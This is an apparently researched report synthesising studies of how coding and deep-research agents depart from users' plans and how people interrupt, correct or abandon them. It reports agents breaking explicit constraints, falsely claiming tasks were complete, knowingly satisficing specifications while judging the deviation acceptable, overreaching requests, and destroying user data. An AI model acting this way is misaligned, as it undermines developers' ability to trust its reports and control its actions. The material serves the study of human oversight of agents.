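| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
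| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In the most common kind of departure, the agent went against something the developer had said she wanted. One agent was asked to let a single database column be empty and turned that small change into a full migration procedure. Others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Some of these instructions may have been part of an accepted plan, but the researchers did not record whether they were.

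The second row comes closest to showing an agent depart from what someone meant. In one session, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. When the developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?", the agent replied that there was no need to, because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

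This is a plausible reading of a vague request. Both designs fetch a long list in portions, and the work on the server can be almost identical, but only one gives the reader buttons for moving between pages, which the developer apparently took for granted. The agent's first reply hinted at the difference by saying it would make the page "scrollable", but the agent decided to go ahead in the same message. Plan mode would have given the developer a chance to object, if they noticed the word. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of misreadings to requests that were ambiguous or left out something important.

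Across all episodes, the researchers attribute 36.5% to a failure to follow a clear instruction, 15.4% to an underspecified instruction, 11.1% to acting before gathering enough information, and 9.5% to expanding the scope. They could not determine the cause in 26.9%. These figures are less reliable than those for the forms of departure, because the model's labels for causes matched the agreed human labels only 72% of the time. The largest category also explains little, since saying that an agent failed to follow an instruction mostly restates that it broke a constraint.

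Agents that go beyond a request often treat a question as an order. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets a stricter test for such cases. Under its scoring rules, an agent asked "Why is this slow?" should diagnose the problem but may not rewrite the code, even if the agent wrote it. An earlier instruction such as "Implement the following plan" does authorize changes, and a question asked during the work neither cancels nor extends that permission. An accepted plan therefore also serves as a record of which changes the user has allowed.

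### Editors, command lines and change over time

The researchers found about 13 episodes per 100 user messages in editors and five per 100 at the command line. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that command-line agents stray less, because people tend to delegate larger pieces of work to them and may see, and so complain about, fewer of the individual steps. The share of faulty code may be low at the command line for a similar reason, or because the agents found more of their bugs by running the code first.

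Damage by command-line agents reached beyond the code more often than damage by agents in editors. At the command line, 31% of damaging episodes affected the state of the project, such as its version history, and 8% affected something external, such as a live service. In editors, the figures were 13% and 2%. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface itself may not be responsible. But the main differences in form remained when the researchers compared only sessions saved with SpecStory.

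From February 2025 to April 2026, the fitted trend fell by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages. Part of this drop may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. Better models are another likely reason, and the study can't separate the two.

Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach also made up a shrinking share of episodes, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing one. The growth in the share of broken constraints is statistically significant in editors and at the command line separately. The growth for misreported work isn't significant in either, so the shift towards command-line agents may account for much of it. Because the total number of episodes fell, the larger share doesn't mean that agents broke constraints more often. The change in mix fits the idea that training has improved what tests can measure,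 such as working code, faster than it has improved attention to a particular developer's wishes.

### How people find out

Developers can notice a step that departs from the plan or their intent while the agent works, or find it in the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only about a third cited a risky command or a file the agent shouldn't touch.

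The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched that closely. They relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent "starts doing random things". Otherwise they discovered departures afterwards from the diff and the tests, though some trusted the plan to tell them what the agent had done.

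Each of these checks catches some departures and misses others. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents compare the output with the requirements, which should expose a missing feature but not an unwanted one. Inspecting the diff, as 56% do, can expose unwanted changes, but 51% find it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 20% log or audit the agent's actions. Without such a record, a developer is unlikely to discover that the agent skipped a check the plan required, because the omission doesn't show in the code.

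The agent's own report is often wrong, though it is the easiest thing to read. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked the agent to verify that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were done. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they often see agents claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken.

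Agents could pause and tell the user when they are about to depart from the plan, provided they can detect the departure. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who intervene because agents change too much, 59% wanted a check-in before a departure, compared with 34% of the others.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent can knowingly depart from a requirement without counting this as a mistake. In "specification satisficing", the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement and then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. It may decide that the requirement can mean something else, that some of the cases the requirement covers won't arise, that a weaker version is good enough, or that another requirement matters more.

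Their example is a program that converts raw data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, a method called refine should fix them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was right. It rejected this because a failed field with no new data would have lost its original error message. Instead, it decided to merge all the old and new data, even though this could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

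An agent asked whether it made a mistake can answer no because it has already accepted its own interpretation. Wang and Zhang therefore have the agent, before it writes any code, advise the people who wrote the task on where its choices differ from their requirements. They then tell it that the requirements will stay as they are and ask it to check each choice again. On 113 long programming tasks, this raised one model's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. The gain disappeared when they left out the adviser's role and asked directly, but that comparison used a single run and comes down to about seven tasks. A user reviewing a plan could similarly ask the agent which of her requirements it would need to change to make its plan correct.

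### What complaints can't show

Because Tang and colleagues start from complaints, they miss departures that nobody noticed and those that the developer fixed without comment. A developer may just correct a small bug in the editor, but is more likely to complain when the agent ignores an explicit instruction. Faulty code is therefore probably more common relative to broken constraints than the table suggests.

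The data on harm have the same limit, because they cover only the consequences that developers noticed before the session ended. If the sales export includes test orders and nobody checks the totals, no complaint appears in the log. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only visible harm was that the developer spent extra effort and lost trust in the agent. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent changed a login system's configuration and destroyed user data, and its next changes would have deleted the user accounts again.

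Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of visible resolutions required explicit correction by the user. An episode enters the dataset only if the developer corrected the agent or complained, so the study can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. If an agent breaks something, sees a test fail and repairs it before the developer says anything, the dataset normally doesn't include it.

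Suppose 100 of an agent's substeps diverge from the plan or the developer's intent. The agent catches 60 itself, and the developer fixes 20 without complaining, overlooks 10 and complains about 10. Only the 10 she complains about can enter the dataset. If the agent then repairs nine of those and she repairs one, the study will find that 90% of resolutions followed her pushback, even though the agent dealt with 60 of the 100 without her.

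The 91% also covers only the 1,504 of 16,118 episodes (9.3%) whose resolution was recorded in the log. In about 1,376 of these the agent fixed the problem after pushback, in 83 the developer took over, and in 45 the agent corrected itself. The outcome of the other 14,614 episodes is unknown. Many were probably resolved, since people tend to report that something is broken but move on without comment once it works. In others, the developer may have closed the chat and done the work herself.

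The figure suggests that agents can often repair a departure once someone points it out. But the logs undercount takeovers, because they include only those that the developer mentioned in the chat. Self-correction is rare overall but more common for malformed commands, where it ended about 20% of the resolved episodes. A failed command immediately returns an error message, so the agent can detect the problem without the developer's help, but it gets no such message when it builds infinite scroll for someone who wanted page numbers.

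## Interrupting, correcting and abandoning the agent's approach

When the developer notices that the dates in the sales export are wrong, she can interrupt the agent, correct it after it finishes, or abandon its approach. If the agent had checked the date format with her first, she might not have needed to do any of these.

A user who interrupts the agent has to be watching at the right moment and may be left with half-changed files, but she doesn't have to wait for work she is going to throw away. If she lets the agent finish and then pushes back, she can do something else while it works, but she then has to read the result, explain the problem, wait, and check again. If the agent stops to check in, she has to break her concentration to answer, and the agent sits idle if she is away. If she abandons the agent's approach, she loses its work and the time she spent reading it, but she no longer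 has to repair a design she doesn't want.

Interrupting, correcting and abandoning an agent's approach overlap in practice. An interruption that ends the session is also an abandonment, and so is a message that tells the agent to undo everything.

### How often users object

The best public record of such exchanges is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It collects sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers have enabled Entire, an open-source tool that saves coding-agent sessions to a separate branch of the repository and records which committed lines came from the agent and which from a person. The paper's figures changed between versions. The September 2026 version, used here, covers almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, more than three times as many sessions as the April release.

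The researchers measured objections only in the Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's work on it) and pushed back after 45.7%, so they objected to about half of all turns. In one session, a user asked for changes to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

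The 4.5% figure for interruptions is fairly reliable, because each interruption leaves a marker in the log. The 45.7% figure for pushback depends on a small language model that classified each message using the conversation before it. The researchers told it to count changes of mind as pushback, including "on second thought, skip the tests". When they tested how well it separated pushback from other messages, its labels matched the human labels in 79 of 100 cases. The 45.7% would hardly change if the errors went both ways about equally, but the true figure could be roughly 25% or 67% if they all went one way.

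The rate of pushback is also much higher than the five to 13 episodes of misalignment per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found, partly in the same collection. They counted only breakdowns by the agent, and counted each one once, however many messages the developer needed to get it fixed. Users can therefore push back half the time without the agent making a new mistake in half of its turns.

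Probably little of the pushback comes from users changing their minds about the whole goal. Another model, which classified users by their behaviour over a session, labelled them "mind changers" in fewer than one session in ten. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Pushback was especially common in work on user interfaces, at 74%, which fits the earlier finding that people often can't describe the look they want until they see a candidate design.

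Interruptions are especially common when an agent finishes planning and is about to act. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was the call that ends plan mode, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent before it changes any code. In Claude Code this call also submits the plan for approval, so many of these interruptions are probably users rejecting a plan. A rough calculation supports this. If Claude Code received about 69% of the 229,000 prompts, the same as its share of sessions, users interrupted it about 7,100 times, and about 1,050 of those interruptions (14.7%) followed the call that ends plan mode. The agents made 2,966 such calls, so users interrupted at about 35% of them, close to the 39% of plans that Anthropic says Claude Code users reject.

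### How much of the agent's code survives

Users committed 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote. They deleted about 30%, and either the agent or the user overwrote the rest. In the April release, the committed share was 44.3%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 69%.

Someone may delete a function and write the same idea differently in another file, so a deleted line isn't always wasted. The researchers checked 100 deletions, and in 92 of them, nothing similar reappeared in the commit. But even code that nobody commits can be useful if it shows the developer what she doesn't want.

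The larger problem is that SWE-chat misses the clearest failures. Entire publishes a session only when it leads to a commit, so if our developer discards everything and closes the window, her session never enters the data. If 20% of all agent-written lines belonged to such sessions, the share that survived would be 47.5% instead of 59.4%. The 59.4% figure also excludes the quarter of sessions in which a person wrote all the committed code. Most of these users probably wanted explanations or help with version control, but some may have thrown out the agent's attempt and written their own.

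A high survival rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent's code was better. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of their lines survived, compared with 56% when people wrote more of it. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have produced better-targeted code in the sessions where they wrote nearly all of it, or users may have checked it less.

### Why users step in and where they want to be asked

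The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly step in, as mentioned earlier, because the agent has misunderstood them, chosen a poor approach or changed too much. The researchers compared these reasons with the points at which developers want the agent to stop and ask. Of the 70 possible pairs, 14 showed a significant positive association, and nine of those 14 concerned scope. These are three examples:

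| Reason for stepping in | Wanted check-in | Wanted by those who gave the reason | Wanted by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| Agent changed more than asked | When it departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
| Agent used too much time or money | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers want to be asked at the points where they have seen agents go wrong. This is plausible, but the survey can't show whether the bad experiences came before the preference. A developer who cares a lot about cost will probably both stop expensive runs and want a warning about them, even if no agent has ever spent much of her money.

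Developers who step in because of risky commands are an exception to this pattern, as they weren't significantly more likely to want any particular check-in. Yet 65% of respondents want the agent to ask before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, more than the 57% who want a check-in about ambiguous instructions. Many people apparently want to be asked before a risky change even if they haven't experienced one going wrong.

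Some of these check-ins would be much easier to build than others. A program can count tokens and pause at a limit, but an agent has to recognise that an instruction is ambiguous before it can ask about it. The agent that built infinite scroll for someone who wanted page numbers apparently didn't recognise the ambiguity.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why users interrupt, based on usage data rather than a survey. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by cause. The most common cause was that the user wanted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interruptions weren't necessarily a sign that the agent had done something wrong. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next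 step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed.

Claude also sorted 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for passwords or other access (12%), and to ask for approval (11%). The developer's question about refunds would probably count as clarifying a request.

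Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, users interrupt more often (4.5% of turns) than agents ask questions (about 3%), which surprised Baumann and colleagues. They seem to count only questions the agent asks through a special tool, so they would miss a question at the end of an agent's message. The two studies also cover different users, and neither shows whether the agents ask about the right things.

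### From approving to watching

In the same Anthropic study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

As people gain experience, they seem to trust the agent more but also interrupt it more, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they supervise it. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rising interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action.

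There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. At the time, Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved actions one by one because they hadn't changed the settings. Anthropic has since made its auto mode the default, so newer data could help separate these explanations. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people may have been inclined to work this way from the start.

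Part of the increase may also come from users interrupting commands they would otherwise have refused. A user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, but with auto-approval she has to interrupt, so interruptions rise even if she objects as often as before.

Still, 9% is a small share, and The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same data by writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Whether 9% is a lot depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose it goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's, because the experienced user's tasks are harder. If every interruption catches a mistake, the experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches a slightly smaller share of the mistakes, 45% compared with the new user's 50%.

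Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reading. But most of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the output, and the developers in the study by Kumar and colleagues usually followed along, though with a researcher present. The findings may differ partly because people disagree about what counts as monitoring. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. A developer who waits 20 seconds for an answer sees what the agent is doing, but she might not tell an interviewer that she monitors it.

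Watching the agent matters more in long turns, but average interruption rates mostly reflect shorter ones. In both datasets, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 to 55 minutes. Anthropic's other data suggest that people are less involved in demanding work. In customers' API tasks, 87% of tool calls for the simplest work showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex work. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the only change had been that experience made people step in more, interventions should have risen, so better models seem to have had a larger effect among staff.

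The evidence supports part of Anthropic's reading, that experienced users approve fewer individual steps. It also shows that they still sometimes stop the agent, perhaps after an occasional look, but not that they watch closely enough to notice when a long run goes wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing interruptions with the agent's actual mistakes, measuring how many mistakes users stopped and how long they took to do so.

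### Restarting, reverting and taking over

Sometimes corrections don't work. In one SWE-chat session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. A respondent in Wu and colleagues' study wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions."

In the survey, 37% of respondents often restart sessions that have become too long or confused. A developer can restart and keep the same design by giving the agent the accepted plan and the code so far in a new session. She can also abandon the design, for example because the agent has put the whole export into one function that nobody will be able to maintain. The survey doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of restart. Some restarts are also involuntary, and a quarter of respondents often lose progress when the agent's context resets unexpectedly.

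Reverting removes the code but can keep the conversation, so the agent still has the earlier explanations. SWE-chat includes a user who undid work that the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach. Undoing work is easy when the agent has changed only files under version control, but harder if it has also sent an email or altered a live database, because going back to an earlier commit doesn't undo those. When Wu and colleagues asked an open question about what would make people give agents more autonomy, 19% of respondents wanted mistakes to be reversible or limited in their damage, for instance through checkpoints.

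Cases where a developer takes over and writes the code by hand are harder to find in the logs. If the developer keeps the agent's explanation of how the report page works but writes the export herself, her commit in SWE-chat contains only human code. Some of these cases may look like many of the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, in which the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before it had delivered anything useful.

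### Closed pull requests

A pull request leaves a public record even when nobody merges it. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by other users). Projects merged 71.5% of them. The researchers then read 600 rejected ones, drawn from all five agents, to find the main reason for each. They could no longer open 38, which left 562:

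| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| Feature or change not wanted | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Only setup or test content | 13 |
| Agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Unclear description, licence problem or wrong branch | 13 |

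The agent's failure to follow a reviewer's requests, sometimes over several rounds, was the main problem in only nine cases. This doesn't show that agents usually respond well to correction, because in 228 cases nobody tried to correct them. Codex users also tend to iterate in private before they open a pull request, so many failed corrections would never appear in the data.

Some of the duplicates may be restarts. If a developer dislikes an agent's first attempt and asks for another, the project gets two pull requests for the same change and has to close one. Others may come from teams that run several attempts at once, planning to keep the best and close the rest. In one of the examples, a maintainer closed a pull request because another had combined all the related changes.

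*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reached a similar result with a different classification. It attributes 35.7% of 353 rejections to a visible failure by the agent and 31.2% to causes in the project's workflow, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. Visible failures accounted for 48% of Codex's rejections and 24% of Devin's. But in Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 54% of Devin's, so the higher share of visible failures doesn't make Codex the worse agent. The difference mainly shows that a closed pull request is a poor measure of failure unless somebody reads why it was closed.

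Large pull requests seem to put reviewers off. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compares agents with human contributors, and in its sample, every pull request that reviewers rejected for its size came from an agent. A maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample complained, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The person who closes a pull request often isn't the one who gave the agent its task, and closing it takes much less effort than explaining how to fix 40 files.

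### What discarded work costs

The clearest measurement of how AI affects the time a task takes comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The developers had expected it to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time.

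Discarded output was one of the likely reasons. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of what the AI generated, according to METR's list of contributing factors, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed on his blog. They had spent time prompting, waiting for and looking at the rest without using it. Most also reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code, and developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output.

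Cleaning up can't explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up account for nine per cent of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Without them, the task would still take 108 minutes. Some of the remaining extra time probably went into prompting and waiting. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes turning to social media while a prompt ran and staying there well after it had finished, though much less during the study. The participant had also lost time over the years fixing the same small violations of the project's conventions, and thought that stored instructions could prevent many of them.

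METR's later results are more favourable to AI but much less certain. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first study, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% (confidence interval for the change in time: −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by an estimated 4% (−15% to +9%).

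METR considers these data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. Time was also hard to record when people worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it doesn't trust the size of the estimated speedup.

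Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

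None of the later results show how much output developers still discard. METR's first trial counted the generations that developers accepted (44%), while SWE-chat counts the lines that they committed (59%), so the difference doesn't show that agents have improved by 15 points. A developer can accept a generation and still delete half its lines before committing. The time developers lose by discarding output has also changed. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, she may lose only the few minutes she spent reading the result. In early 2025 she would more likely have waited while the agent worked.

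### One more correction or a fresh start

Suppose the developer has found a serious mistake and could either correct the agent once more or start again. If the correction fails, she will start again anyway. One more correction is worth trying when

c < p × R

where c is the time a correction takes her, p is the chance that it works, and R is the time she would need to get a good result from a fresh start. The time she has already spent isn't in the formula, because she can't get it back either way.

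The following numbers are purely illustrative. A correction takes six minutes, including checking the result, and a restart takes 30. At first she thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent's approach can be repaired. If it can, each correction has a 60% chance of working. If it can't, no correction will work. Every failure should make her less confident that the approach is sound:

| Corrections that have failed | Chance the approach can be repaired | Chance the next correction works | Average time if she corrects once more | Time if she restarts now |
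|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 42% | 23.4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 48% | 29% | 27.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 27% | 16% | 31.1 minutes | 30 minutes |

She should correct the agent twice and then start again. The exact number depends on the figures, but in every case the reason to stop is that failed corrections are evidence against the approach. Someone who keeps thinking "it must be nearly there" is ignoring that evidence. If she could write the export herself in 20 minutes, she should do that after a single failure instead of spending 30 minutes on a restart.

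Corrections take longer as the work grows, because she may have to reread the whole change each time. Restarting also wastes more work, since it throws away the parts that were right. If 38 of 40 files are fine, she is usually better off repairing the other two. The agent might also report that a correction worked when it didn't. If she believes it, she has to deal with the problem later, and the table doesn't include that extra work.

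A fresh start also works only if something changes. If the agent got the dates wrong because she never told it which format the page uses, a new session with the same request will probably go wrong the same way. She would do better to include what she learned from the failed attempt in the new request, such as the name of the function that formats the dates.

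## Scoping and revising the plans of deep-research agents

The developer can open the exported file and see whether the dates are right, but someone who asks a deep-research agent to compare heat-pump subsidies in four countries has no equally simple check. If the agent never found out that one country ended its scheme last spring, the report will describe the old scheme, cite a government page for it and still read well. Checking the citations may not reveal the error, because each one can support its sentence.

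### How a research plan differs from a coding plan

A coding plan usually leads to something the developer can run, and tests can at least partly show whether it works. Most research questions have no such test. A reader can notice that a source is missing only if she knows it exists or goes looking for it. Some tools list the pages the agent opened as well as the ones it cited, so she can see what it read and didn't use, but not the pages it never found.

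The goal is also more likely to change during research than during coding. A developer who wants an export button still wants it if a library turns out not to work. But if a research agent finds that installers raised their prices as soon as a subsidy began, the user may decide that prices are the more important question.

The agent has to revise its own steps too. Sridhar and Selvan (2025), who helped build Google's Gemini Deep Research, describe in *How Deep Research Works* how it chooses its next search by looking at what is still missing. In one of their examples, a search for the best roller coaster for children returns a list of the ten best roller coasters. The page is on topic but doesn't show that any of the ten suits a child, so the agent has to keep looking, even though it could already write a confident report with ten citations.

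### From the first question to the finished report

A user can influence the research through her first request, her answers to the agent's questions, the plan, messages during the run, and follow-up requests once she has the report.

OpenAI advises people to state their goal, scope, time period and preferred format in their first request. ChatGPT users can also restrict a search to certain websites or give those sites priority. Restricting the search excludes unreliable pages, but also any good page that contradicts the chosen sites.

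If a request is vague, the agent can ask what the user means or show a plan. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), the Gemini team gave the example "tell me about batteries", which could mean recent inventions or one particular battery chemistry. A human intern would ask which, but the team chose to show a proposed plan because people who are new to a topic often don't know what there is to ask about. Someone comparing American and European food rules may not think of labelling until they see it in the plan.

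A plan can also reveal an assumption that the agent wouldn't have thought to ask about, but only if the user reads it. In early tests, the Gemini team saw nobody edit the plan. Users could already change it by typing in the chat, but the team added an "edit" button, and most people still pressed "start". The team gave no figures, and many of those plans may have been fine. Claude Code users, by comparison, reject 39% of plans. The products and dates differ, but users also have less reason to be careful with a research plan, since a bad report wastes a few minutes and doesn't change anyone's files.

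*DRACULA* (2026) provides some evidence that agents should show people options. It is a dataset of the actions that users wanted scientific research agents to take while preparing a report. Users with the same query chose different actions because they had goals they hadn't stated. Language models predicted these choices best when given a user's full history of past choices, which helped more than what users reported about themselves. An agent that only asks people to describe what they want may therefore miss preferences that they would reveal by choosing between possible steps.

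The main tools offer quite different amounts of control, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* and Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*:

| | ChatGPT (November 2026) | Gemini (January 2026) | Claude (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Web, chosen sites, files, connected apps | Google Search, files, Gmail, Drive | Web, connected apps |
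| Clarifying questions | Sometimes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Editable plan | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Changes during the run | Focus and sources | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Help pages are incomplete and the tools change quickly, so a feature may exist even if it isn't mentioned. But Anthropic recommends ordinary web search to people who want to steer Claude more, which suggests it designed Research for people who would rather leave the details to the agent.

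Steering an agent during a run is fairly new. In November 2025 ChatGPT began to let people add information to a running query without starting again, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* (2025). Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that users had often complained that they couldn't change a request once the research had begun. Perplexity also accepts follow-up questions during a run and asks clarifying questions about broad queries beforehand, according to its *What's new in Advanced Deep Research*. Mistral's *Can I cancel a running Deep Research?* says that users can stop a run but can't resume it afterwards, which gives them less control than steering would.

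The Gemini team distinguishes three kinds of follow-up to a finished report. The user may want a fact from the pages the agent has already read, a change to the report itself, such as a shorter section, or new research. The first two are quick, but a user who notices a gap often can't tell whether the agent has already read a page with the answer or will have to search again.

### Dividing a research plan with an agent

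In *Cocoa*, Feng, August and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed study of people editing research plans. They first interviewed nine PhD students and went through the students' project planning documents. All nine wanted AI to help them find and understand papers, but they preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves, partly because AI did it badly and partly because they learned from doing it. One said that the tinkering "is as helpful as the final result", and another worried that the work would no longer feel like their own.

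The team then built Cocoa, a document editor with an agent in it. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one, edits its steps as she would any bulleted list, and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time, and the agent pauses when it reaches one of her steps. Before the next step uses a result, she can correct it, for instance by removing irrelevant papers or adding one the agent missed. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

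Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields tried Cocoa between October and December 2024. Each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window that used the same GPT-4o agent. The plans they completed with Cocoa contained 86 steps. Participants edited 28 of them (33%), added 12, deleted four and reassigned 15.

Cocoa's users edited plans far more than Gemini's users apparently did. They had a researcher watching, had just learned how to edit, and cared about the question. Gemini's users could change the plan only before the run, but Cocoa's users often changed a step after seeing what an earlier one had produced. One reran a paper search to cover their preferred conferences and journals, then changed the rest of the plan to fit the new results.

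Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and nobody rated it lower. They spent 34% of the session just looking at results, compared with 54% with the chat, and more time correcting them. Ease of use did not differ significantly, and neither did ratings of how useful and insightful the output was, with a median of 3.5 for both. So the study shows that people could direct the agent better, but not that they got better research out of it. The chat showed no plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of editing a plan from the benefit of running it step by step.

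In the lab, most participants assigned every step to the agent, including those that Cocoa had given to the user by default. Some were curious how the agent would do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do their own steps properly. The 15 reassignments were therefore mostly from the user to the agent.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects, and they assigned more steps to themselves, though Feng and colleagues don't report how many. They kept steps that involved making strategic decisions, writing and developing arguments, running experiments, reading important papers closely, and working out what was new about their idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another had the agent find the key literature, took a step to add observations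 from their own interviews, and then had the agent suggest interventions using both. This person would have given the agent more steps if the project had still been in initial exploration.

These seven participants had volunteered for a second study of the same tool, so they probably liked it more than average. But the change from lab to field is a reason to be cautious about other short experiments, because people who have 25 minutes with somebody else's agent have little reason to keep a step that takes an afternoon.

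Users will hand over some of the steps they keep for themselves as models improve, because they keep those steps only to get a better result. A researcher who reads the classic papers to develop her own judgement will still have a reason to read them herself. A better agent could use the interview notes, but it would still have to get them from her.

The participants also disagreed about how far ahead to plan. They liked having a full plan for a literature review, where the steps are predictable. For brainstorming, a few preferred to decide on each step after seeing the result of the previous one. When Cocoa replaced outdated steps, some wanted to keep the old ones because their results could be useful later.

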